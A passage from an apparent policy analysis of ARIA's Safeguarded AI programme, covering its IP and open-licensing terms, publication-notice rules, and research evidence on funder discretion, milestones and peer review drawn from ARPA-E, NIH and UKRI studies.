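- **Documents and other work that isn't software** carry a Creative Commons Attribution (CC-BY) licence, which lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, if they credit the source.
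- **Software** carries both the MIT licence and the Apache 2 licence, and each user chooses which to follow. Both let people copy, change and sell the code.
- **Patents** come with a non-aggression pledge, a public promise not to use them to attack others.

ARIA requires two software licences, MIT and Apache 2, because some projects can accept only one of them. For example, Apache 2 conflicts with version 2 of the GNU General Public Licence, which covers a lot of free software, but MIT doesn't. The advantage of Apache 2 is that it expressly grants permission to use the contributors' patents.

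ARIA says it wants this openness so that ideas can move freely between teams, and because it hopes the tools will eventually let many parties check whether AI systems comply with internationally agreed rules. A government is unlikely to trust a rival country's proof that an AI system is safe if it can't inspect the software that checked the proof.

ARIA also planned to reward theory teams for sharing. It proposed a confidential survey twice a year in which teams would rate how well the others collaborated, and it planned to check whether teams were using each other's results. It aimed to estimate each team's "Shapley value", a game theory measure of how much a member adds to a group, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined. A team would score well if everyone else adopted its notation, even if its own theorems were modest.

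### What is left for the commercial clauses

If the battery group had written its modelling language under the TA1.2 terms, a US firm could download the code and sell products based on it without paying the university. ARIA would also receive nothing, because its fee is 25% of what the university receives.

The equity cap would have just as little effect. A postdoc who wanted to build a company around the language would need only the licence everyone has, so the university would have no reason to expect shares in return. The inventor's right to negotiate first would be worth little because competitors could use the same code.

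A university that releases its software under the MIT licence can't literally follow the clause on government prices. The clause requires it to "ensure" that government bodies get the best price on any product that uses the results, but it can't control what other companies charge for products that use the software, and it can't add a pricing rule to the MIT licence. A government department could still use the original software for free.

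The commercial clauses could still apply to a few things. The agreement's definition of IP includes trade marks and know-how, and neither software licence lets people use a product's name. If the language became popular, the university could license the language's name to a spin-out that sold training and support, and the 10% cap would presumably apply to that deal. The university could also charge for older software the group brought to the project, because the calls require open release only for IP that the project creates.

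That gap could undermine the openness ARIA wants. If the new language worked only with the group's older, proprietary proof checker, outsiders could read the language but not check anything with it. ARIA should settle this with each team at the start. Clause 15.2 helps by requiring the university to tell ARIA if the project turns out to need more background IP.

Universities should also check where the open-release terms appear in their agreement. The funding letter and the standard conditions take precedence over the project description, so the duty to seek commercial uses could override open-licence terms that appear only in the project description. In its climate agreement with Southern Cross, ARIA dealt with this by making the university's commercial rights "subject to" the programme's IP pledge and exempting pledged results from that duty. It left the equity cap and the government pricing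 rule unchanged.

### How the terms differ between calls

| Call | What teams must share | What they can keep |
|---|---|---|
| TA1.1, theory (April 2024) | Documents, software and patents, under the open terms above | Background IP |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3, software (February 2025) | The same | The same |
| TA1.4, society (October 2024) | Open-access outputs, with open-source code and documentation | Patents, as the call has no pledge |
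| TA3, applications (August 2024) | A non-commercial licence to use data they provide for TA1 and TA2 research | Models, techniques and control systems |
| Original TA2, machine learning (August 2024, later cancelled) | No open release of inventions | Trade secrets, and patents without a pledge |
| Cybersecurity (May 2026) | All specifications and proofs | Software and tools, with conditions |

ARIA doesn't name licences for TA1.4, so a team there could choose one that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release their changes. A TA1.1 team couldn't impose that requirement, because people could choose the more permissive MIT licence instead.

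ARIA's usual commercial terms matter most to the five university projects in TA3. ARIA treats the models and control systems these teams build as the teams' property. It also agreed with each team what that team could share with the others, and barred anyone from passing this "specification information" outside the programme without permission. A hospital that wouldn't publish its data might accept these terms.

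The TA3 data licence covers research in "TA1 and TA2", but TA2 no longer means machine learning. A team that licensed its data in 2024 should check that ARIA doesn't read the licence as covering the new TA2, where companies are building products.

ARIA wanted secrecy for the original TA2 because it worried about leaks of powerful AI. Its *Request for EOI TA2* (2024) allowed patents without a pledge but suggested that trade secrets would usually be better, since a patent application eventually makes the invention public.

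### The cybersecurity compromise

In its May 2026 cybersecurity call, ARIA tries to combine the two approaches. Teams own the software they verify but must publish the specification and the proof. ARIA wants outsiders to be able to inspect a security claim and its evidence, and companies to have something to sell.

This division is hard to maintain because a proof about a program usually refers to the program's code, and in some verification languages the two are in the same file. If the battery group published the full proof for a secure battery controller, it might also have to publish most of the controller's code. A team that wants to keep its code private should agree with ARIA what counts as a "proof artefact" before it chooses its tools.

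Publishing the specification may also help competitors more than ARIA expects. The call cites a 2025 benchmark in which AI models, working only from specifications, produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. AI has improved a great deal since then, so a rival could give the published specification to a newer model and get its own version without copying any of the original code. The first team would still have its customers and experience, but owning the code would protect it less.

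Teams that own software must take steps towards selling or deploying a verified system within 12 months of the project's end. Otherwise, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require them to release the system openly. Projects in the first round finish by the end of November 2027, so their teams have until November 2028.

The deadline is harder for a university to meet than for a company, because the university's postdocs may have left when the grant ended, whereas a company can keep its engineers working on the product. ARIA doesn't define the "steps" a team must take. A signed trial with a grid operator would surely count, but a lecturer's plan to apply for more funding might not. A group with no commercial plans could release the software itself, which would at least let it choose the licence.

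ARIA also says in this call that it won't negotiate its funding terms, although it will discuss the project's activities, milestones and budget. Applicants therefore can't count on paragraph 5 to fix unclear clauses, as universities in other calls might. They can still ask ARIA to explain in writing how it interprets a clause, and try to define terms such as "proof artefact" in the project description.

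### Publishing papers and code

ARIA wants 30 days' notice before anyone publishes a project's results, where practicable, and always requires at least 48 hours. The notice allows time to discuss whether to file a patent application first, because publishing an invention usually prevents anyone from patenting it in the UK afterwards. ARIA cannot veto publication under this clause, so once the university has given notice, it can publish even if ARIA would have preferred a patent.

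The 48-hour notice period can start later than the email arrives, because ARIA treats an email that arrives after 5 pm or on a non-working day as arriving on the next working day. Notice emailed at 6 pm on a Friday would count from Monday, so the paper could go online on Wednesday. Sending a paper to a conference for confidential review probably doesn't count as publication, but posting it publicly the same day would.

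The notice rule fits software badly because ARIA's definition of results includes code and data, so each update to a public code repository is arguably a publication. A TA1.2 team that shared its work every day would have to send a notice every day. ARIA should accept a single notice at the start of the project covering all routine updates. The team could send a separate notice if it found something worth patenting, though under the pledge it would have little reason to patent anything.

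The clause also covers publication "by any person", so the university is responsible for what its partners and students publish. If a PhD student posts a chapter online without telling anyone, the university could be in breach. ARIA sees many of the results before publication, through reports and visits, but must treat them as the university's confidential information.

A university also needs ARIA's agreement before it issues a press release about the grant itself. The rule doesn't mention research findings, so the press office could promote a new theorem without asking, as long as it credited ARIA and the 48 hours had passed.

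UKRI mainly wants people to be able to read the results. Grant condition RGC 12 requires universities to publish under UKRI's open access rules, which make research articles free to read as soon as they appear. ARIA's standard conditions don't require publication, so an ARIA-funded TA3 team could keep a new control technique secret and sell it.

For software, ARIA's terms are the stricter ones, at least in TA1. UKRI's open access rules cover articles and books but not code, so a group with an EPSRC grant could publish a paper about its proof checker and sell the program, while a TA1 team would have to release both. If the battery group expected to earn money from its software, it would have more freedom with EPSRC or in TA3 than in TA1. If it mainly wanted other researchers to use the software, TA1's terms would suit it well, because the technology transfer office couldn't later decide to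 charge for the software.

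## Evidence on funder discretion, milestones and peer review

Research on other funders somewhat supports letting a programme director overrule reviewers, as ARIA does, but is less favourable to short-term deliverables in basic research. Peer review is better at weeding out weak proposals than at ranking good ones. Most of this evidence comes from energy technology and biomedicine in the United States, and only some of it applies to mathematicians working on AI safety.

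### How ARPA-E's directors used reviewers' scores

The most useful evidence on discretion comes from ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research. ARIA's founding chief executive was one of ARPA-E's first programme directors, according to *People, Places & Things* (2026), and the two agencies choose projects in similar ways. At ARPA-E, outside experts score every full proposal, a programme director recommends which to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. Because directors are free to ignore the scores, researchers can compare the projects directors chose with those that scored highest.

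*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares ARPA-E's selections with reviewers' scores for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. A typical proposal had three reviews, with scores from 1 to 5. For each programme, Goldstein and Kearney worked out which proposals would have won if ARPA-E had funded the same number in order of average score. In a programme on car batteries, for example, ARPA-E funded 9 of 74 proposals, so any winner from outside the top nine counted as "promoted" by the director.

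Of the 165 projects in the study that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted. The directors still paid some attention to the scores, since the figure would have been nearer 69% if they had ignored the scores completely. Each extra point in a proposal's average score raised its chance of funding by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under a strict ranking by score.

Directors gave more weight to a proposal's best review than its worst. When Goldstein and Kearney analysed the highest and lowest scores together, only the highest helped predict funding. Among proposals with the same average, directors also tended to prefer those that divided the reviewers, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. The battery group's proposal, which four reviewers called exceptional and four disliked, would probably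 have had a better chance at ARPA-E than in a call that ranks proposals by average score.

Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers described as "creative". Among proposals with the same average score, the chance of funding was about 13 percentage points higher if one of three reviewers used the word. This finding is less secure, because the researchers tested 15 words and "creative" appeared in only 2% of reviews.

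Some ARPA-E programme directors used their freedom much more than others. The share of funded projects that a ranking would have rejected ranged from about 30% to 91% across programmes, according to the National Academies' official review of the agency, *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). The agency-wide average is therefore a poor guide to any one director, and Safeguarded AI has had only two directors. The review doesn't independently confirm Goldstein and Kearney's findings, because they did its statistical analysis.

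### Whether the directors' choices paid off

Goldstein and Kearney then checked what the 165 projects had produced. About 45% had led to a publication, 42% to a patent application and 32% to some commercial progress, such as private investment or a product. After allowing for programme, type of organisation and award size, they found that promoted projects did about as well as the others.

Two of the 15 comparisons were exceptions. Projects that would have lost under a ranking by lowest score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 percentage points less likely to produce any of the three results. With 15 comparisons, one or two differences like these could arise by chance.

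"About as well" is also imprecise. The best estimate is that promoted projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to lead to a publication, but the margin of error runs from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. The study makes it unlikely that the directors' choices were disastrous, but they may have made results noticeably worse.

A bigger limitation is that directors chose both groups of projects. A fair test of directors against panels would include the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down, but the researchers couldn't observe what became of those. If directors were good at spotting weak proposals with high scores, a panel would have funded some weak projects that ARPA-E avoided, and the study understates the value of discretion. If directors rejected strong proposals through error or prejudice, the study overstates it. Directors may also have given extra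 help to the projects they had promoted, which would make their choices look better.

Goldstein and Kearney cite an earlier study by Goldstein and Venky Narayanamurti, which found that ARPA-E's projects performed well on patents and publications compared with those of other funders in the US energy department. That comparison is closer to the choice a university faces between ARIA and EPSRC. But the study compares whole agencies, so it can't separate the effect of discretion from the effects of milestones, budgets or the kind of team that applies. Kearney also declares an interest as an investor with a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

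### Changing and stopping projects

ARPA-E reviews its projects every quarter, much as ARIA does. According to the National Academies, ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. At that rate, ARIA would end about one of the 22 theory projects in Safeguarded AI. ARIA may end projects more or less often than ARPA-E, but the figure suggests that a funder can hold a broad power to terminate projects and seldom use it.

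Smaller changes were common. At least 45% of ARPA-E's projects had a milestone added or removed, and the true figure is probably higher because the database didn't separately record changes to a milestone's target or deadline. On average, project budgets also grew by $0.2 million and durations by half a year.

ARPA-E's directors rated each project red, yellow or green every quarter. The table gives the chance of each rating in the following quarter.

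| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of ARPA-E's red projects had a better rating three months later, and some recovered after several red quarters in a row, so one red rating doesn't necessarily mean the end of a grant. However, a university research office can't use ARPA-E's figures to predict how often ARIA will give each colour. ARPA-E rated 55% of project quarters green, but it used green for projects that were on track, whereas ARIA reserves it for exceptional progress.

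The records are also fairly reassuring about changes of director. About 70% of ARPA-E's projects changed director at least once, and the National Academies found no link between a change and early termination or a poor final rating. Projects that changed director were more likely to lead to a patent application. At Safeguarded AI, however, the new director took over while ARIA was rewriting the programme's aims. A change of aims is a greater risk to a project than a change of director if the programme no longer has a use for the project's results.

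It is harder to tell whether this intervention improves the research. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E's staff responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that had money or time cut also produced less in the short term than projects of a similar final size. The paper concludes that active management reduces the risk across a set of projects, because staff can stop funding the weaker ones.

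The cuts themselves could explain part of the difference. Suppose one team plans a £400,000 project from the start, and another plans for £600,000 but loses a third of it halfway through. The second team may have bought equipment or hired a postdoc for work it can no longer finish, so it would probably produce less with the same £400,000. If so, the study overstates how well the directors picked out failing projects.

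Milestones also bring delays. The US energy department runs a separate fusion energy programme in which awardees must show that they have completed agreed milestones. According to *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2026), reviews and payments tended to take months instead of weeks. Most awardees valued the expert reviewers' criticism, but many felt that reviewers asked broad questions that had little to do with whether a team had met its milestone, which delayed the department's confirmation.

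This problem poses less financial risk to an ARIA team, because the team claims its costs every quarter whether or not it has met a milestone. It could still lose weeks to an open-ended review. The battery group could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what evidence will show whether it has met each milestone, such as a proof that passes a named checker.

### Freedom against short-term deliverables

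The best-known study of freedom in research funding is less favourable to ARIA's methods. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the careers of biomedical scientists in the United States and found that those funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, did better than those funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder. The institute funds scientists for longer, leaves them freer to choose their work and tolerates early failure. The NIH has shorter review cycles and asks for more concrete proposals.

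A theory by Gustavo Manso, one of the three researchers, would explain this. As the National Academies summarise it, short-term rewards and strict rules for ending failing projects work well when people are improving something they already understand. People looking for something entirely new will often fail at first, so they need a funder that tolerates failure and gives them a long time to recover from it.

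The result favours some features of ARIA's funding and counts against others. ARIA tolerates failure in principle, since it lets teams renegotiate and says that showing an idea to be infeasible can be an excellent result. But its quarterly milestones look more like the NIH's approach than Howard Hughes's. Most of the university awards listed earlier are also short, and a mathematician on a short award has little time to recover from a failed approach, even with a patient programme director.

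EPSRC's standard grants are closer to the Howard Hughes model than anything ARIA usually offers, because they are longer and involve very little monitoring. But they also differ from that model, because EPSRC funds a defined project and the group then has to compete for its next grant with whatever results it has. A researcher who spends three years on a failed proof may be better off with EPSRC during the grant but worse off afterwards.

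ARPA-E's experience suggests that milestones need not discourage exploration if the funder changes them readily. Nearly half of its projects had a milestone added or deleted, while only 6% ended early. A group considering ARIA funding could ask existing teams how often the programme director has rewritten a milestone instead of marking it as missed, which would be better evidence of ARIA's tolerance of failure than the agreement is.

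The Howard Hughes study probably exaggerates the benefits of freedom, because the institute chooses elite scientists who might have done better than their peers under any funder. The science blog Nintil argues that the reported effect may be too large to be true, and notes that Azoulay himself is unsure how well the model would work on a larger scale. The two funders also differ in several ways, so the study can't show how much harm quarterly milestones would do on their own.

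### What reviewers' scores predict

Two analyses of NIH grants seem to disagree about whether peer reviewers can recognise good research. The first, which the National Academies cite, found that grants with better scores had better results, even among applicants with similar records. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse led to 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents.

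*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed 102,740 of the same grants, all with scores in the top 20 percentiles. It found that the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity.

Both analyses can be right. In Fang and colleagues' figures, a score ten percentile points worse was associated with about 1.3 fewer publications and 96 fewer citations. That adds up to a lot of research over thousands of grants, but individual grants vary so much that a score barely helps predict which of two good proposals will produce more.

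Both analyses also leave out the proposals that NIH rejected. If reviewers are good at recognising hopeless ideas, studies of funded proposals alone understate what peer review contributes. Among strong proposals, scores predict so little that a funder probably loses little by letting a director choose. The risk is greater when a director funds a proposal that nearly every reviewer thought was poor.

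### How far reviewers agree

The best UK evidence comes from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the part of UKRI that funds social science. In *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, Jerrim and de Vries (2020) analysed 15,047 reviews of 4,144 proposals that the ESRC handled between 2013 and 2018. The correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal was only about 0.2, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

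Among proposals that other reviewers had rated highly, a single negative review was associated with a fall in the chance of funding from about 55% to 25%. ESRC scored proposals from 1 to 6 and typically rejected those averaging below 4.5 before a panel discussed them. A proposal with scores of 6, 6 and 1 would average 4.3 and probably be rejected. An ARPA-E director might well have funded it, because directors there gave so little weight to the lowest score. The study may overstate one reviewer's power, because some harsh reviews will have identified a real flaw that the panel would have found anyway.

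Reviewers nominated by applicants gave far higher scores than independent reviewers, and the two sets of scores were almost unrelated. Yet applications with a good review from a nominated reviewer were much more likely to be funded. A programme director who knows the field could discount an overly generous review, but may also have friends among the applicants.

Hill argues in *Disagreements in peer review* that there are good reasons to expect reviewers to differ. For example, a mathematician who doubts the battery group's theorem and an engineer who likes its controller may both be right. The low correlation between reviewers becomes a problem when a funder treats the average of two or three such opinions as a precise measurement.

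Average review scores become more stable as reviewers are added. The UK Government's Metascience Unit reported in 2025 on UKRI's pilot of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. Consistency rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A standard formula suggests that the gain came simply from the number of reviewers. If the scores of any two reviewers have a correlation of *r*, the consistency of an average of *k* reviewers is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With ESRC's correlation of 0.2, this gives:

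| Reviewers | Predicted consistency | Metascience Unit's result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.67 | Not given |
| 9 | 0.69 | 0.7 |

The match may be partly luck, because the two sets of reviews covered different subjects. But it suggests that applicants are about as consistent as ordinary reviewers, and that UKRI's explainable AI call, with about eight reviews per application, should produce a much steadier ranking than a typical ESRC competition did. Distributed review also avoids the need to recruit nine reviewers in the ordinary way, which Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* says funders would find exceptionally hard.

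In the Metascience Unit's survey, 84% of applicants said the work had expanded their knowledge of the field, and 88% said it had improved their grant writing. The government plans to introduce the method in every research council, according to the Research on Research Institute's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*.

A ranking can be consistent but wrong if the reviewers share a bias. In a randomised experiment that the National Academies describe, evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own expertise. If nine reviewers share a dislike of novelty, averaging their scores makes the ranking reflect that dislike more consistently. This bias could affect the explainable AI call even though UKRI asked for speculative research, and it is the main reason for a funder to let a director make some decisions.

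### Lotteries and rejection by staff

Partial randomisation is another way to deal with unreliable scores. Reviewers decide which applications are good enough to fund, and the funder then draws lots among those near the budget limit. In the earlier example, the battery group's proposal averaged 3.75 and its rival's averaged 4.00. The battery group's scores were so divided that a different eight reviewers could easily have moved its average by almost a point, so drawing lots between the two would have been almost as accurate as ranking them.

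A UK Government unit ran trials and simulations of partial randomisation and concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to call it highly effective. Other UK funders have tried it too. The British Academy draws lots among all applications for its small research grants that pass a quality check, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC, 2025) compared the applicants and winners in four rounds of a partly randomised scheme with those in four ordinary rounds.

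Comparisons like NERC's can show whether a lottery changes who gets the money, although with just four rounds on each side they would detect only large effects. Finding out whether the research is better would instead require following the winners and losers of a draw for several years. This would be an unusually fair test of what a grant achieves, because only luck would separate the two groups.

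UKRI is also leading an experiment on rejection by staff (Stafford, 2026). Staff predict which proposals are least likely to succeed, and researchers compare the predictions with the outcomes, without affecting any real decisions. If the predictions are accurate, UKRI could save reviewers' time by rejecting such proposals early. But if success means winning the grant, accurate predictions would show only that staff can predict a panel's decision. The experiment doesn't test ARIA's case for programme directors, which is that they can find good projects a panel would miss.

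### From batteries to proofs

The evidence from ARPA-E applies better to Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity teams than to its theory teams. Most ARPA-E projects started at technology readiness levels 2 to 4, where a team has at least formulated a concept and may be testing it in a laboratory. The cybersecurity teams are much closer to this kind of project. ARPA-E told applicants with basic research to try another office of the energy department, so it would probably have sent many of the theory teams elsewhere.

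ARPA-E's directors also had clearer targets. The car battery programme's goal was to cut the cost of a battery system to $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical one cost $800 to $1,200. A director could see from a few numbers how far a team had to go. A director overseeing a theory project has to judge whether a partial proof is nearly complete or permanently stuck, and is more likely to cut the wrong project. Active management would therefore probably work less well for pure mathematics than ARPA-E's record suggests.

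For applied AI, the bias may be in the opposite direction. AI has changed faster than battery chemistry, so the power to redirect a project is more valuable, as ARIA's cancellation of the original TA2 suggests.

Unlike ARIA, ARPA-E also lets applicants reply briefly to reviewers' comments before the director decides. If these replies helped ARPA-E's directors see which criticisms were mistaken, ARIA's directors may be worse at picking out good proposals that got bad reviews. ARIA could adopt this step cheaply.

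The Howard Hughes study is a better guide for the theory teams because it concerns academics doing basic research. Mathematicians depend less on laboratories than biomedical scientists do, but they need long horizons at least as much, since a hard proof can take years with little sign of progress. A theory group should therefore give more weight to the evidence for longer, freer funding than to ARPA-E's good experience with quarterly reviews. A cybersecurity group has more reason to put ARPA-E's experience first.

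### Judging ARIA by its own results

None of these studies covers an ARIA award. ARIA's latest annual report gives the money it has committed and the number of teams it funds, but these figures don't measure the quality of the research. Auditors and parliamentary committees can check whether ARIA spends its money properly. Finding out whether its projects achieve more than EPSRC's would have done requires a comparable group of EPSRC projects.

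It is also early to judge ARIA's theory projects. ARIA opened its call for them in April 2024, so the oldest have run for less than three years. Goldstein and Kearney thought it too soon to judge ARPA-E's research when its longest-running projects had begun six years earlier.

Anyone who simply counted the papers from Safeguarded AI's university teams and compared them with those from EPSRC grants would run into several biases.

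| Difference between the awards | Effect on the count | Which funder looks better than it should |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA pays the full cost of a project | More money per project | ARIA |
| ARIA's university awards are usually shorter | Less time to write papers | EPSRC |
| ARIA looks for riskier ideas | More early failures, with any large successes coming later | EPSRC, at first |
| ARIA's directors meet researchers before a call opens | They may attract people who already publish a lot | ARIA |
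| ARIA's theory teams must release their software | Useful work that doesn't appear as papers | EPSRC |

ARIA also encourages its theory teams to use each other's results, which could raise their citations without any outsider finding the work useful.

Counting results per researcher per year would remove much of the bias from the size and length of awards. Bias from the choice of applicants is harder to remove, because a researcher who publishes a lot with ARIA's money might have done the same with EPSRC's. The samples are also small, so comparing the 22 theory projects with 22 EPSRC grants would reliably detect a difference in the share that had published only if it was about 40 percentage points or more.

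Papers are a poor measure of this programme. A more informative measure for a theory project would be whether another team has built software on the result, and for a cybersecurity project, whether the verified system withstood the red team's attacks.

ARIA already has most of what a better study would need. Outside reviewers score every full proposal, as they do at ARPA-E, so researchers could find out how often ARIA's directors overrule the reviewers and how those projects turn out. Researchers could also fill the largest gap in the ARPA-E research by following the proposals ARIA rejected, some of which will have received funding elsewhere.

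Researchers would need ARIA's cooperation to see its records, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the agency. ARPA-E let Goldstein and Kearney work with confidential records on its premises and remove anything that identified applicants before they took the data away. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a former acting head of ARPA-H, the equivalent US agency for health, calls for this kind of testing and argues that governments are copying the ARPA model without knowing which parts of it work.
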